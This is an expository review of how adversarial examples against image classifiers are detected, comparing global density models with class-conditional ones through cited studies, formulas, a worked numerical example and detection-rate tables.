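# Detecting adversarial examples: models of all the data and models of each class

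## Adversarial examples and detection as a statistical test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier assigns it the wrong class. A classifier is a program, in this field usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, an attacker might make small changes to the pixels of a cat photograph until a network that had labelled it "cat" labels it "dog", although people still see a cat. Here "cat" is the source class, which the input belonged to before the change, and "dog" is the assigned class, which the attacked network gives it. Detection aims to flag such inputs before anyone acts on the wrong label.

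High accuracy on ordinary images does not prevent the attack. In *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2021) attacked a network that classified 92.84% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered correctly classified images so that the network assigned each one a wrong class that they had picked at random. Most work on detection reports results on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. MNIST is easier to defend, and some detectors that work on it fail on CIFAR-10.

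### What limits the size of the change

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define an adversarial example relative to a natural input, one that nobody created with harmful intent. The altered input must be close to the natural one, and the classifier must assign it a different class. Without the limit on distance, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to label it a dog. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

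Researchers measure how close an adversarial image is to the original in three main ways. The $L_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ, the $L_2$ distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. All three approximate how similar the images look to a person, though Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none does so perfectly. In an extreme case, they made a network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no one can see.

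In many systems, nobody looks at the images. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that a detector still limits how much an attacker can change them, because larger changes move an image further from clean data. When they increased the strength of an attack on CIFAR-10, the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected peaked at about 13%, at an intermediate strength. The attack did not take the detector into account.

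### The attacks that recur in the experiments

Three attacks appear repeatedly, and all use the gradient of the classifier's loss. This gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it moves the network towards the wrong answer.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step in that direction and shifts every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$. For a target class $t$ and a loss $J$ the altered image is

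$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,t)).$$

FGSM is quick to compute, but it does not search for the smallest change that would fool the model. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as a multi-step variant of FGSM. PGD takes repeated steps and after each one pulls the image back within the permitted distance from the original.

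The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small change and a wrong classification at the same time, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the network's raw output for class $i$, before conversion to probabilities. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two aims, and $\kappa$ sets how far the target class must lead the next-highest class before a larger lead stops improving the attack's objective. With $\kappa=0$, the network only just classifies the altered cat as a "dog", which makes it a low-confidence example; larger values give high-confidence examples. Wang and colleagues define the two kinds by probability instead. Their low-confidence attack stops as soon as the target class is ahead, and their high-confidence attack continues until the network gives that class a probability above 90%. A detector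 that rejects only low-confidence classifications will miss high-confidence examples. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a larger $\kappa$ also makes an example built on one network more likely to succeed against another.

### The four parts of the test

A statistical detector starts from the hypothesis that the input is clean and looks for evidence against it. The test needs a reference distribution that describes clean inputs, a score that measures how badly the new input fits that distribution, and a threshold on the score. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, it keeps the classifier's label.

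A simple detector in the review by Miller and colleagues has all four parts. A clean MNIST digit usually forms a single connected white region. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount, leaves isolated white specks around the digit. The reference distribution describes the number of white regions in clean digits, the score is the number in the new image, and the system rejects an image with too many. This count alone separated attacked from clean digits with an area under the curve of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

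Photographs of cats have no such convenient count, so designers describe clean data more fully, often with a density, a function that is high where clean inputs are common and low where they are rare. The global density, $p(x)$, describes all clean data, and the class-conditional density, $p(x|c)$, describes only the clean data of class $c$. A global detector scores an input against one model of all the clean data and ignores the label, while a class-conditional detector's score depends on how well the input fits its assigned class. Either kind can work on raw pixels or on features, which are the numbers that a layer of the classifier computes from the input. Many detectors use features from the penultimate layer, the last one before the network's decision.

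### Measuring how well a detector works

Different detectors score inputs in different units, but converting the scores to p-values puts them on a common scale. An input's p-value is the share of clean inputs that score at least as anomalous as it does. If 3 in 1,000 clean images score at least as anomalous as a new image, the new image's p-value is 0.003. A system that rejects every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will reject about 5% of clean inputs if the reference distribution is accurate.

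That 5% is the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags. A designer can use clean data alone to set the threshold for an acceptable false positive rate, but needs adversarial examples to measure the detection rate at that threshold. Loosening the threshold so that the detector flags more inputs raises both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve is a common summary of a detector's quality, but it includes performance at false positive rates that no one would accept in practice.

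Wang and colleagues therefore count only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is below 0.2, a measure called pAUC-0.2. Writing $D(f)$ for the detection rate at false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{pAUC-0.2} = \int_0^{0.2} D(f)\,df.$$

A perfect detector has $D(f)=1$ throughout and scores 0.2. A detector whose score carries no information flags adversarial and clean inputs equally often, so $D(f)=f$, and the area is that of a triangle:

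$$\int_0^{0.2} f\,df = \frac{0.2^2}{2} = 0.02.$$

Dividing a pAUC-0.2 score by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 0.2. A score of 0.15 means an average of 75%, while random guessing averages 10%. This average does not give the detection rate at any particular threshold. The upper limit is also high, since a system with a false positive rate of 0.2 rejects one clean input in five.

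### Clean data alone, or known attacks as well

Some designers fit the detector to clean data only and treat unusual inputs as suspect. Others generate adversarial examples with known attacks and train a second classifier to separate these from clean inputs. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), for example, first trains an ordinary classifier and makes an adversarial version of every training image with one chosen attack. It then freezes this classifier, attaches a small network to one of the classifier's layers, and trains that network to output the probability that an input is adversarial.

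A detector built this way learns to recognize traces of the attacks in its training set, and a new attack may leave different traces. Miller and colleagues report in their review that this detector did not generalize well from some attacks to others. The best result they cite for it against CW on CIFAR-10 is a detection rate of 81% at a false positive rate of 28%. Even training on the same attack can be insufficient. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two other trained detectors, which caught at least 98% of CW examples on MNIST after training on CW, but on CIFAR-10 the same designs reached a detection rate of 70% only at a false positive rate of 40%.

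A detector trained on one attack can still detect some examples from another, though. Wang and colleagues trained an existing detector called SID on FGSM examples and tested it on CW. On CIFAR-10, it scored a pAUC-0.2 of 0.149 against high-confidence examples and 0.141 against low-confidence ones, or average detection rates of about 74% and 71%.

Fitting a detector only to clean data avoids the need to guess which attacks will come, but the detector may also flag unusual inputs that are not attacks, without distinguishing the two. The survey *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (2020) separates intentional anomalies, which are adversarial examples, from unintentional ones, such as a picture of something that belongs to none of the classes.

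A detector that seems unsupervised may also rely on labelled attacks. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) do not regard Openmax as truly unsupervised because, although it models clean features, its designers tune several of its settings on labelled attack examples. The same doubt applies to any detector with settings chosen by looking at the attack it would later face.

### What the attacker knows

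A detection rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew. In a detector-unaware attack, the attacker can compute the classifier's gradients but does not account for the detector. In a detector-aware attack, the attacker tries to fool both. The usual method is to add a term to the attack's objective that falls as the detector's score gets closer to that of an ordinary input. The attacker then searches for a change to the input that makes the classifier output the class the attacker wants while keeping the score below the detection threshold.

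The literature has several names for these cases. Carlini and Wagner distinguish zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. The limited-knowledge adversary knows how the defender trained the detector but has no access to the trained detector, and so must develop attacks against a substitute. Wang and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows only the classifier and "white-box" for one who also knows the detector. Other authors use "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier alone, so the term needs checking in each paper.

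Researchers disagree about whether a detector should be judged against attackers who know about it. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they studied by tailoring an attack to each, and they treat stopping an attacker who is unaware of the detector as the minimum for any defence. In their review, Miller and colleagues reply that full knowledge of a detector would normally require an insider. An attacker can reconstruct a classifier by sending it many inputs and recording the labels, but may have no similar way to probe the detector. This argument depends on secrecy, and they acknowledge that an attacker can probe the detector if the system answers "don't know" whenever it flags an input and the attacker sees that answer.

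### When rejecting is more useful than correcting

The main alternative to detection is to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), for instance, describes training a network on adversarial versions of its training images, so that it still labels an altered image of a cat as "cat". Such training somewhat reduces accuracy on clean inputs, according to Wang and colleagues, and may leave the network vulnerable to attacks it was not trained on.

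In *When Not to Classify*, Miller and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether anyone benefits from the correct label. They argue that this depends on who sends the image and who receives the decision. If an attacker intercepts and alters an honest user's image, a correct label is useful when the decision reaches the user or another intended recipient, but not when the attacker intercepts the decision too. A correct label is also not useful when the attacker alters and submits an image from a private collection, because no legitimate user wanted that image classified.

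Their case is stronger because standard encryption would prevent interception, the only one of these routes on which a correct label has any value. Published attacks also assume that the attacker knows the image's true class, which an interceptor generally does not. If the classifier would have got the original image wrong, an interceptor's changes may accidentally correct the mistake. The usual experiments therefore fit an attacker who supplies the image better than one who intercepts it. The analysis covers only digital inputs. The later review explicitly excludes physical attacks such as defacing a road sign, where a passing car still needs to read the sign correctly.

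Knowing that an input has been attacked can also be more useful than knowing its label. A car that detects interference with its image recognition can slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. A hospital can repeat a scan instead of basing a diagnosis on a tampered one. A system that controls access to a building should refuse entry when a face image is doubtful, because letting in the wrong person does more harm than turning away the right one.

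For these reasons, Miller and colleagues put detection first and classify only the inputs that pass. A corrective classifier can also serve as a detector if the system flags every input on which it disagrees with an ordinary classifier, but mistakes by either classifier on clean inputs then cause false alarms. Any detector that rejects the inputs it flags denies some legitimate users an answer. According to the later review, detection may be impractical where an adequate detection rate would mean rejecting too many clean inputs.

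## Choosing the reference distribution: all data or one class

An altered photograph of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" still looks like a cat, so it stands out among photographs of dogs but not among photographs of many animals.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls this kind of oddity a conditional or contextual anomaly, one that is anomalous in a specific context such as a time or place. For example, 25°C is an ordinary temperature in London in July but not in January. The right reference distribution is then $p(x|t)$, where $t$ is the context, rather than $p(x)$. *Out of Context* (2026) reports that most existing methods nevertheless fit a single distribution to all contexts together. For adversarial examples, the context is the assigned class, which the attacker has tampered with, so the detector tests whether the input and its label match.

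### Why the global density stays high

Let $\pi_c$ be the share of clean data that belongs to class $c$. The global density is the sum of the class densities, weighted by these shares:

$$p(x)=\sum_c \pi_c\,p(x|c).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

$$p(x)\ \ge\ \pi_c\,p(x|c)\quad\text{for every class } c.$$

Taking logarithms for the source class $s$ gives

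$$\log p(x)\ \ge\ \log p(x|s)-\log(1/\pi_s).$$

The global log-density of an input can therefore be at most $\log(1/\pi_s)$ below its log-density in the source class. This limit is 2.3 nats (natural-log units) with 10 equally common classes and 6.9 with 1,000. If an altered image of a cat is still typical of cats, its global log-density is therefore at most this far below its log-density in the cat class, whatever label the classifier gives it.

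Even these figures overstate the loss. A clean photograph that is clearly of a cat has almost no density under the other classes, so its global density is close to $\pi_s\,p(x|s)$. An altered photograph with the same density under the cat class has a global density at least as high, so a global detector that accepts the clean photograph must also accept the altered one. The detector can catch the attack only if the alteration makes the image unusual for a cat, which some real attacks may do.

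### What the conditional test gives up

A defender might worry that a test against one class will miss inputs that resemble no clean data at all, such as random noise. The same inequality, applied to the assigned class $a$, shows that with perfect models this worry is mostly unfounded:

$$p(x|a)\ \le\ p(x)/\pi_a.$$

An input with a very low global density must also have a very low density in its assigned class. If a global detector rejects every input with $\log p(x)<t$, a conditional detector that rejects when $\log p(x|a)<t+\log(1/\pi_a)$ will reject all of the same inputs. The two rules coincide for clean inputs that clearly belong to their assigned class, because $p(x)$ is then almost equal to $\pi_a\,p(x|a)$. The conditional rule raises extra false alarms only on clean inputs that also have appreciable density under another class. These inputs are either ambiguous or misclassified.

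Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, define both tests. Their "marginal detection" rejects an input when $-\log p(x)$ exceeds a threshold set a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for clean training data. Their "logit detection" uses $-\log p(x,a)$, where $a$ is the class assigned to the input, with a separate threshold for each class. Since $p(x,a)=\pi_a\,p(x|a)$, this score ranks the inputs assigned to any one class exactly as $-\log p(x|a)$ does. They argue that if a classifier labels an image of a cat "dog", a perfect model would give that image and label an unusually low joint density, unless the image is ambiguous.

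### A second model's opinion

Bayes' rule shows what conditioning adds to the global score:

$$\log p(x|a)=\log p(x)+\log p(a|x)-\log p(a).$$

The first term on the right is the global log-density. The last term depends only on how common the class is, since $p(a)=\pi_a$. All the new information is in $\log p(a|x)$, the log-probability that the assigned class is correct given the input.

This probability comes from the defender's fitted densities, not from the classifier under attack. If the defender used the classifier's own probability, a high-confidence attack would barely change the score. For example, if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 90%, the score falls by only 0.1 nats. *Learning to Verify* (2026) makes the related point that scores that take little compute and are based on a classifier's outputs may miss adversarial inputs that receive confident wrong predictions. The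 conditional detector therefore needs a second model that disagrees with the attacked one.

If the same model both classifies inputs and detects adversarial ones, most of this advantage disappears. Li and colleagues study generative classifiers, which fit a density to each class and assign an input to the class with the highest joint density. With $C$ classes, the most probable class $a$ has a probability of at least $1/C$ given the input $x$. If the classes are equally common, $\log p(x|a)$ therefore lies between $\log p(x)$ and $\log p(x)+\log C$. With ten classes, the conditional and global scores differ by at most about 2.3 nats.

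Li and colleagues rely instead on the classifier being harder to fool. If the classifier's densities are accurate, an input that passes the test lies close to the clean data of its assigned class, so the label should be right unless the input is ambiguous. They object to separate generative models because such a model can learn very different features from the classifier's, so it may miss an attack that stays within the clean data. This objection is strong against a separate model of $p(x)$ but weaker against separate models of each class, which can catch the attack as long as they still recognise the source class.

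### A worked example

Suppose every input is a single number. Half of the clean inputs come from a first class with distribution $N(-3,1)$, a bell curve centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half come from a second class with distribution $N(3,1)$. An attacker moves an input from −3 to −2.5, where a faulty classifier assigns it to the second class.

The altered input is only half a standard deviation from the centre of its source class. About 62% of clean inputs lie at least that far from the nearer centre, so its global p-value is about 0.62 and no reasonable threshold would reject it. The same input is 5.5 standard deviations from the centre of its assigned class, so its p-value among clean members of that class is only about $4\times10^{-8}$.

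Putting the numbers into the identity shows where the difference comes from:

$$\underbrace{-16.044}_{\log p(x|a)}=\underbrace{-1.737}_{\log p(x)}\ \underbrace{-\,15.000}_{\log p(a|x)}\ \underbrace{+\,0.693}_{-\log p(a)}.$$

Almost all of the evidence comes from the second model indicating that the assigned class is wrong. The log-density in the source class is −1.044, and the global log-density is 0.693 lower. This difference is $\log 2$, the largest that the inequality allows with two equal classes.

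Moving the input elsewhere gives the other possible outcomes. In each row below, the classifier assigns the input to the second class.

| Input | What it resembles | Global p-value | P-value under the assigned class | Which test flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | No clean data | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $4\times10^{-8}$ | Both |
| −2.5 | The source class | 0.62 | $4\times10^{-8}$ | Conditional only |
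| 2.5 | The assigned class | 0.62 | 0.62 | Neither |

The inputs 8.5 and −2.5 are equally far from the centre of the assigned class, so the conditional test gives them the same score. The global test separates them completely because −2.5 lies among clean inputs of the other class, while 8.5 has no clean inputs near it.

### When an attacked input looks typical of the assigned class

An image can fit the last row without looking like a dog. Many detectors test features instead of pixels, and the attack may have moved the image's features into the region where those of clean dog images lie. Its features are then typical of the assigned class, even though a person would call the image a cat.

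Measurements of deep features suggest that this happens often. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) compared clean and attacked images layer by layer. The attacked images moved steadily away from their source class with depth, and in the deep layers they lay within the wrong classes. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances in the last convolutional layer between adversarial images and real images from the ImageNet validation set. Many adversarial images were far from real images of their source class, and the great majority were close to those of the target class.

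A class-conditional detector can fail badly if it models features from a layer where the attack has already moved them most of the way toward the wrong class. Miller and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's test of an earlier detector that scored each input's penultimate-layer features against a density for its assigned class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the images altered by the CW attack had a higher likelihood under this model than the originals did.

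An attack can fit different rows of the table at different layers, because the same image may be typical of cats in an early layer and of dogs in a late one.

### The hypothesis behind class-conditional detectors

In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that an adversarial input is anomalous in at least one layer relative to clean inputs that the classifier assigns to the same class, and that it is typical of clean inputs from its source class. Miller and colleagues had earlier proposed that an attacked input should be "too atypical" of its assigned class and "too typical" of another. The source class is unknown to the detector, but it can try every class except the assigned one and use the best fit.

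Checking whether an input is typical of another class helps to separate attacks from inputs that belong to no class. A picture of something absent from the classifier's training data should fit its assigned class badly, but there is no reason to expect it to fit another class well. When Raghuram and colleagues look for such pictures instead of attacks, they drop the comparison with other classes and score only the fit to the assigned class.

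The reference distribution for class "dog" could be built from clean inputs that truly show dogs, or from those that the classifier labels "dog", including some misclassified cats. Raghuram and colleagues use the classifier's labels when they test the assigned class, and the true labels when they test each possible source class. If the classifier mistakes a clean image of a cat for a dog, the reference set for the assigned class therefore contains some similar images. Raghuram and colleagues expect such a mistake to fit both classes and receive a medium score, while an attack fits only the source class and receives a high one.

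This probably overstates how well a misclassified clean input fits its assigned class. If 7% of the clean inputs labelled "dog" are errors, and these are the least dog-like inputs in the set, none of them can have a p-value above 0.07. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would still reject most of them. But their p-values may be larger than a successful attack's, so a lower p-value threshold can avoid rejecting them.

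### When other variation hides the label

Detection was easy in the worked example because almost nothing varied except the class. The wrong label lowered the log-density by 15 nats, while the log-densities of clean inputs within a class had a standard deviation of 0.7. Real images differ in many ways unrelated to their class.

Suppose we add 3,071 numbers to each input in the example, drawn independently from $N(0,1)$ in both classes, so that it has as many values as a CIFAR-10 image (3,072). The wrong label still lowers the log-density by 15 nats, but the standard deviation of the log-density within a class rises to $\sqrt{3072/2}$, or about 39. If the added numbers are typical, the p-value under the assigned class rises from $4\times10^{-8}$ to about 0.35, so the conditional test misses the attack even with perfect models.

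Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, found the same problem with real images. They calculated that a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of at least 99.999% if the log-density under that class exceeds the log-density under each of the others by 13.8 nats. The log-likelihood of an image is in the thousands and varies between clean images by much more than 13.8 nats. They paired clean test images with the most probable wrong class and found that these mislabelled pairs were not outliers. They attributed this to variation that the label does not explain, such as a cat's position and pose in the picture.

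One remedy is to subtract the global log-density, which removes variation that all the classes share:

$$\log\frac{p(x|a)}{p(x)}=\log p(a|x)-\log p(a).$$

In the extended example, this ratio is −14.3 for the attacked input and about 0.7 for a typical clean one, however many irrelevant numbers each input contains. But the input at 8.5 has a normal ratio even though it resembles no clean data, because the second class still explains it far better than the first. A detector that uses only the ratio therefore loses the class-conditional density's protection against strange inputs. Another remedy is to use features that discard irrelevant variation, but the attack may have changed those features too.

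Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give a separate reason to prefer ratios. A density depends on how the data are encoded. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes every input, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|},$$

where the determinant of the Jacobian matrix $J_f$ measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. The new encoding contains exactly the same information, but it can reverse the order of two inputs, so that the one with the higher density now has the lower. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some encoding will produce almost any ranking one likes. An input can therefore be an outlier in one encoding and ordinary in another, even when the model of the density is perfect.

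Re-encoding the input divides $p(x|a)$ and $p(x)$ by the same stretching factor, so the ratio $p(x|a)/p(x)$, which gives the second model's evidence for the label, is the same in every encoding. The inequality $p(x)\ge\pi_c\,p(x|c)$ also holds in every encoding, for the same reason. However, which inputs count as having a low density depends on the encoding.

### The price of conditioning

Fitting a separate density to each class leaves less data for each density. With 1,000 equally common classes, each one is fitted to a thousandth of the examples. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) points out that density estimation needs a large amount of data in high dimensions. Even a simple model such as a bell curve can have too little data. Over 512 features, it needs a covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together and has 131,328 distinct entries. If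 a class has 512 examples or fewer, the usual estimate of this matrix has no inverse, and the density formula requires one.

Results from *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) may reflect this difficulty. Its detector matched or beat the alternatives on CIFAR-10 against FGSM and a repeated version of it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it did worse than an established detector based on the Mahalanobis distance against the CW and DeepFool attacks. The Mahalanobis distance is how far an input's features lie from a class average, allowing for how the features normally vary. According to the paper, the likely cause is unstable covariance estimates across many dimensions and classes.

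Conditioning also makes the detector depend on how well the second model tells the classes apart. Models of whole images have often done this poorly. Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images. Two of them labelled fewer than half of the images correctly, and a much deeper one reached 72.4%. Fetaya and colleagues obtained 56.8% with their basic model. They raised this to 84.0% by changing the model and its training to give classification more weight, which made the fit to the images slightly worse. By comparison, the ordinary classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked was correct on 92.84%.

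Much of the gap comes from how these models are trained. Training favors models that give clean images high likelihood, and knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to raises its log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats out of thousands. A model can therefore almost ignore the label and still score well. When such a model gives the correct label of a clean image a low probability, the image looks like an attack. The defender must then accept the false alarms or set a threshold that lets more attacks through.

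Fitting the densities to the attacked classifier's features reduces this problem, because those features already separate the classes well. But the densities then provide a less independent check on the classifier's label, since they rely on the same computations that the attacker has manipulated. That manipulation is how attacked images come to look typical of their assigned class.

A nearly perfect model can also be unsafe. Fetaya and colleagues construct a case in which the model is arbitrarily close to the true distribution, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, but an attacker can still fool it on about half of all clean inputs. Nearly all members of one class lie in a thin shell around a ball, with a few inside the ball. Nearly all members of the other class lie further out, with far fewer inside the ball. The model describes the outer class exactly but spreads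 the shell class evenly over the ball and the shell. This is very nearly correct, because in high dimensions almost all of their combined volume is in the shell. Inside the ball, however, the model gives the shell class far too little density and so assigns high probability to the outer class. The attacker only has to move an input a short distance inwards from the shell. Its true class does not change, but the model now gives it the wrong label and a higher likelihood.

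## Using a model of all the data, and when it is enough

A global detector avoids several problems of class-conditional models. It learns from all the clean data at once, so it needs no labels and cannot mistake one class for another. If it works on raw inputs, the owner can replace the classifier without refitting the detector. But it detects adversarial examples only if the changes that fool classifiers also make images unusual for every class.

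### Three ways to score an input

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the clean data. It measures the similarity $k(x_i,x)$ between the new input $x$ and each stored training input $x_i$, usually with a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The anomaly score is

$$\rho-\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x).$$

Training sets the offset $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i, most of which are zero. The setting $\nu$ limits the share of training inputs outside the boundary. The detector rejects any input with a positive score. On raw pixels, a small attack barely changes this score. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.7, while two random images are roughly 20 apart.

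Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) first trains a neural network $f$ to map clean inputs into a small sphere with centre $c$ and radius $R$. Training minimises

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ \|f(x_i)-c\|^2-R^2\big),$$

which shrinks the sphere and penalises any of the $n$ training inputs that fall outside it. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, $\|f(x)-c\|^2$.

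Other detectors use reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds it from that code. After training on clean data alone, it should rebuild clean inputs well and unusual ones badly. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses the distance between an input and its reconstruction as a score. It also compares the classifier's output probabilities for the input and its reconstruction, and passes the reconstructions of accepted inputs to the classifier.

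A small attack adds little to the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder removes a change $\delta$ completely, the squared error rises by about $\|\delta\|^2$, which is at most 3.0 for the 8/255 attack above. We can detect the attack from the score only if the errors of clean images vary by less than this increase, or if the attack also disrupts the reconstruction.

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, replace the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN contains a generator $G$, which turns random codes into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. After training both on normal images, they freeze them and train an encoder $E$ to find a code for any given image. The score is

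$$\frac{1}{n}\|x-G(E(x))\|^2+\frac{\kappa}{n_d}\|h(x)-h(G(E(x)))\|^2,$$

where $h$ gives the features in one of the discriminator's layers, $n$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of pixels and features, and $\kappa$ weights the second term. The second term can register differences in texture or structure that change few pixel values.

The third approach scores an input by its likelihood under a generative model. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, use PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from those before it, row by row:

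$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

To turn the likelihood into a p-value, they rank the new image among $N$ clean training images $X_1,\dots,X_N$:

$$\text{p-value}=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ p(X_i)\le p(x)\}}{N+1}.$$

Clean images should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly, so the model had not merely memorised its training set.

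### Evidence that attacks leave the data

Song and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples mostly lie where clean data are rare, and that classifiers fail there because their training data included few similar examples. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their detector used no information about the classifier or the attacks. It worked best against FGSM and its repeated form, the basic iterative method (BIM). CW and DeepFool usually make smaller changes, but the p-values of their examples were also clearly not evenly spread.

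A repair experiment supports the hypothesis. Before classification, PixelDefend replaces each pixel value with the most probable one within a fixed distance, which moves the image towards more likely ones. Against the strongest attack tested, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* compares PixelDefend, which uses a single model for both detection and repair, to MagNet.

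PixelCNN can notice changes that people cannot because it adds up small surprises over thousands of values. Suppose it predicts each of an image's 3,072 values with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 16. An attack adds or subtracts $\epsilon$ from every value, independently of these errors. Ignoring its effect on later predictions, the log-likelihood falls on average by

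$$3072\times\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\times16^2}=6\epsilon^2\ \text{nats}.$$

At $\epsilon=8$ the fall is 384 nats, almost ten times the standard deviation of 39 among clean images in this model. At $\epsilon=1$ it is only 6 nats. Halving the change makes the evidence a quarter as strong, so detecting visible noise is little evidence that the model can detect the smallest effective attack. Real images also differ in how predictable they are, which widens the spread of clean scores.

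Song and colleagues found that random noise with the same maximum size as the adversarial changes also gave images low p-values, but reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. Low density alone therefore does not explain the misclassifications, and a detector that relies on low density may also reject harmless images from a noisy camera.

Other global scores can miss even an attack of this size. *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification* (Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji, 2026) combined Deep SVDD with autoencoders on CIFAR-10. It gave each class its own centre in the space of codes, but scored an input by its distance from the nearest centre, plus a weighted reconstruction error. The detector is global because the assigned class does not affect this score.

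They tested it on PGD examples that changed pixel values by up to 8/255 and were made without knowledge of the detector. Their better version, which used a variational autoencoder (one whose codes are probability distributions), flagged 11.08% of attacked images and 9.19% of clean ones. With a stricter threshold, the figures were 1.14% and 0.97%. The other version, at its stricter threshold, flagged a smaller share of attacked images (0.21%) than of clean ones (0.46%).

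One likely reason is that the encoder reduces 3,072 values to 128 and discards the fine detail that the attack changes. The altered cat may then stay close to the cat centre, so the detector accepts it. The whole system still handled 79.34% of these attacks, but mostly because the classifier labelled the reconstructed images correctly.

### Testing many inputs together

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whole batches of inputs. Their two-sample test asks whether two sets could have come from the same distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within each set with similarities between them:

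$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from the clean set, $y$ and $y'$ from the set under test, and $k$ measures similarity. Grosse and colleagues used 10,000 random resamplings to estimate how large this quantity becomes by chance, and rejected a batch when its p-value was below 0.05. They repeated each test 200 times and called an attack confidently detected only if the test rejected every attacked batch. About 95% of clean batches passed.

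The test needed only small batches to detect most attacks confidently. On MNIST, it needed 50 FGSM examples or 100 JSMA examples. Ten were enough for an attack that changed the image substantially to fool a linear classifier. The test failed to detect an attack on a decision tree, which changed an average of one pixel, even in batches of 500. On Android malware and medical measurements, batches of 10 to 50 were enough for every attack the researchers could test.

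The test was less successful on single inputs. Grosse and colleagues tried it with a batch of one and also tried several simple outlier tests, but many could not handle such high-dimensional data reliably. The example above shows why batches help. Suppose the detector averages the log-likelihoods of a batch and accepts a false positive rate of 5%. The average varies less between batches than a single log-likelihood does between images, but the attack lowers both by the same amount, so the attack is easier to detect in a batch.

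| Change to each value, $\epsilon$ | Average fall in log-likelihood | Detection rate, 1 input | 10 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 384 nats | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 96 nats | 78% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2 | 24 nats | 15% | 61% | over 99% |
| 1 | 6 nats | 7% | 12% | 29% |

If only one input in five is adversarial, the average falls a fifth as much, and the detector needs about 25 times as many inputs for equally strong evidence. Grosse and colleagues likewise found that their test lost power as they mixed in more clean inputs.

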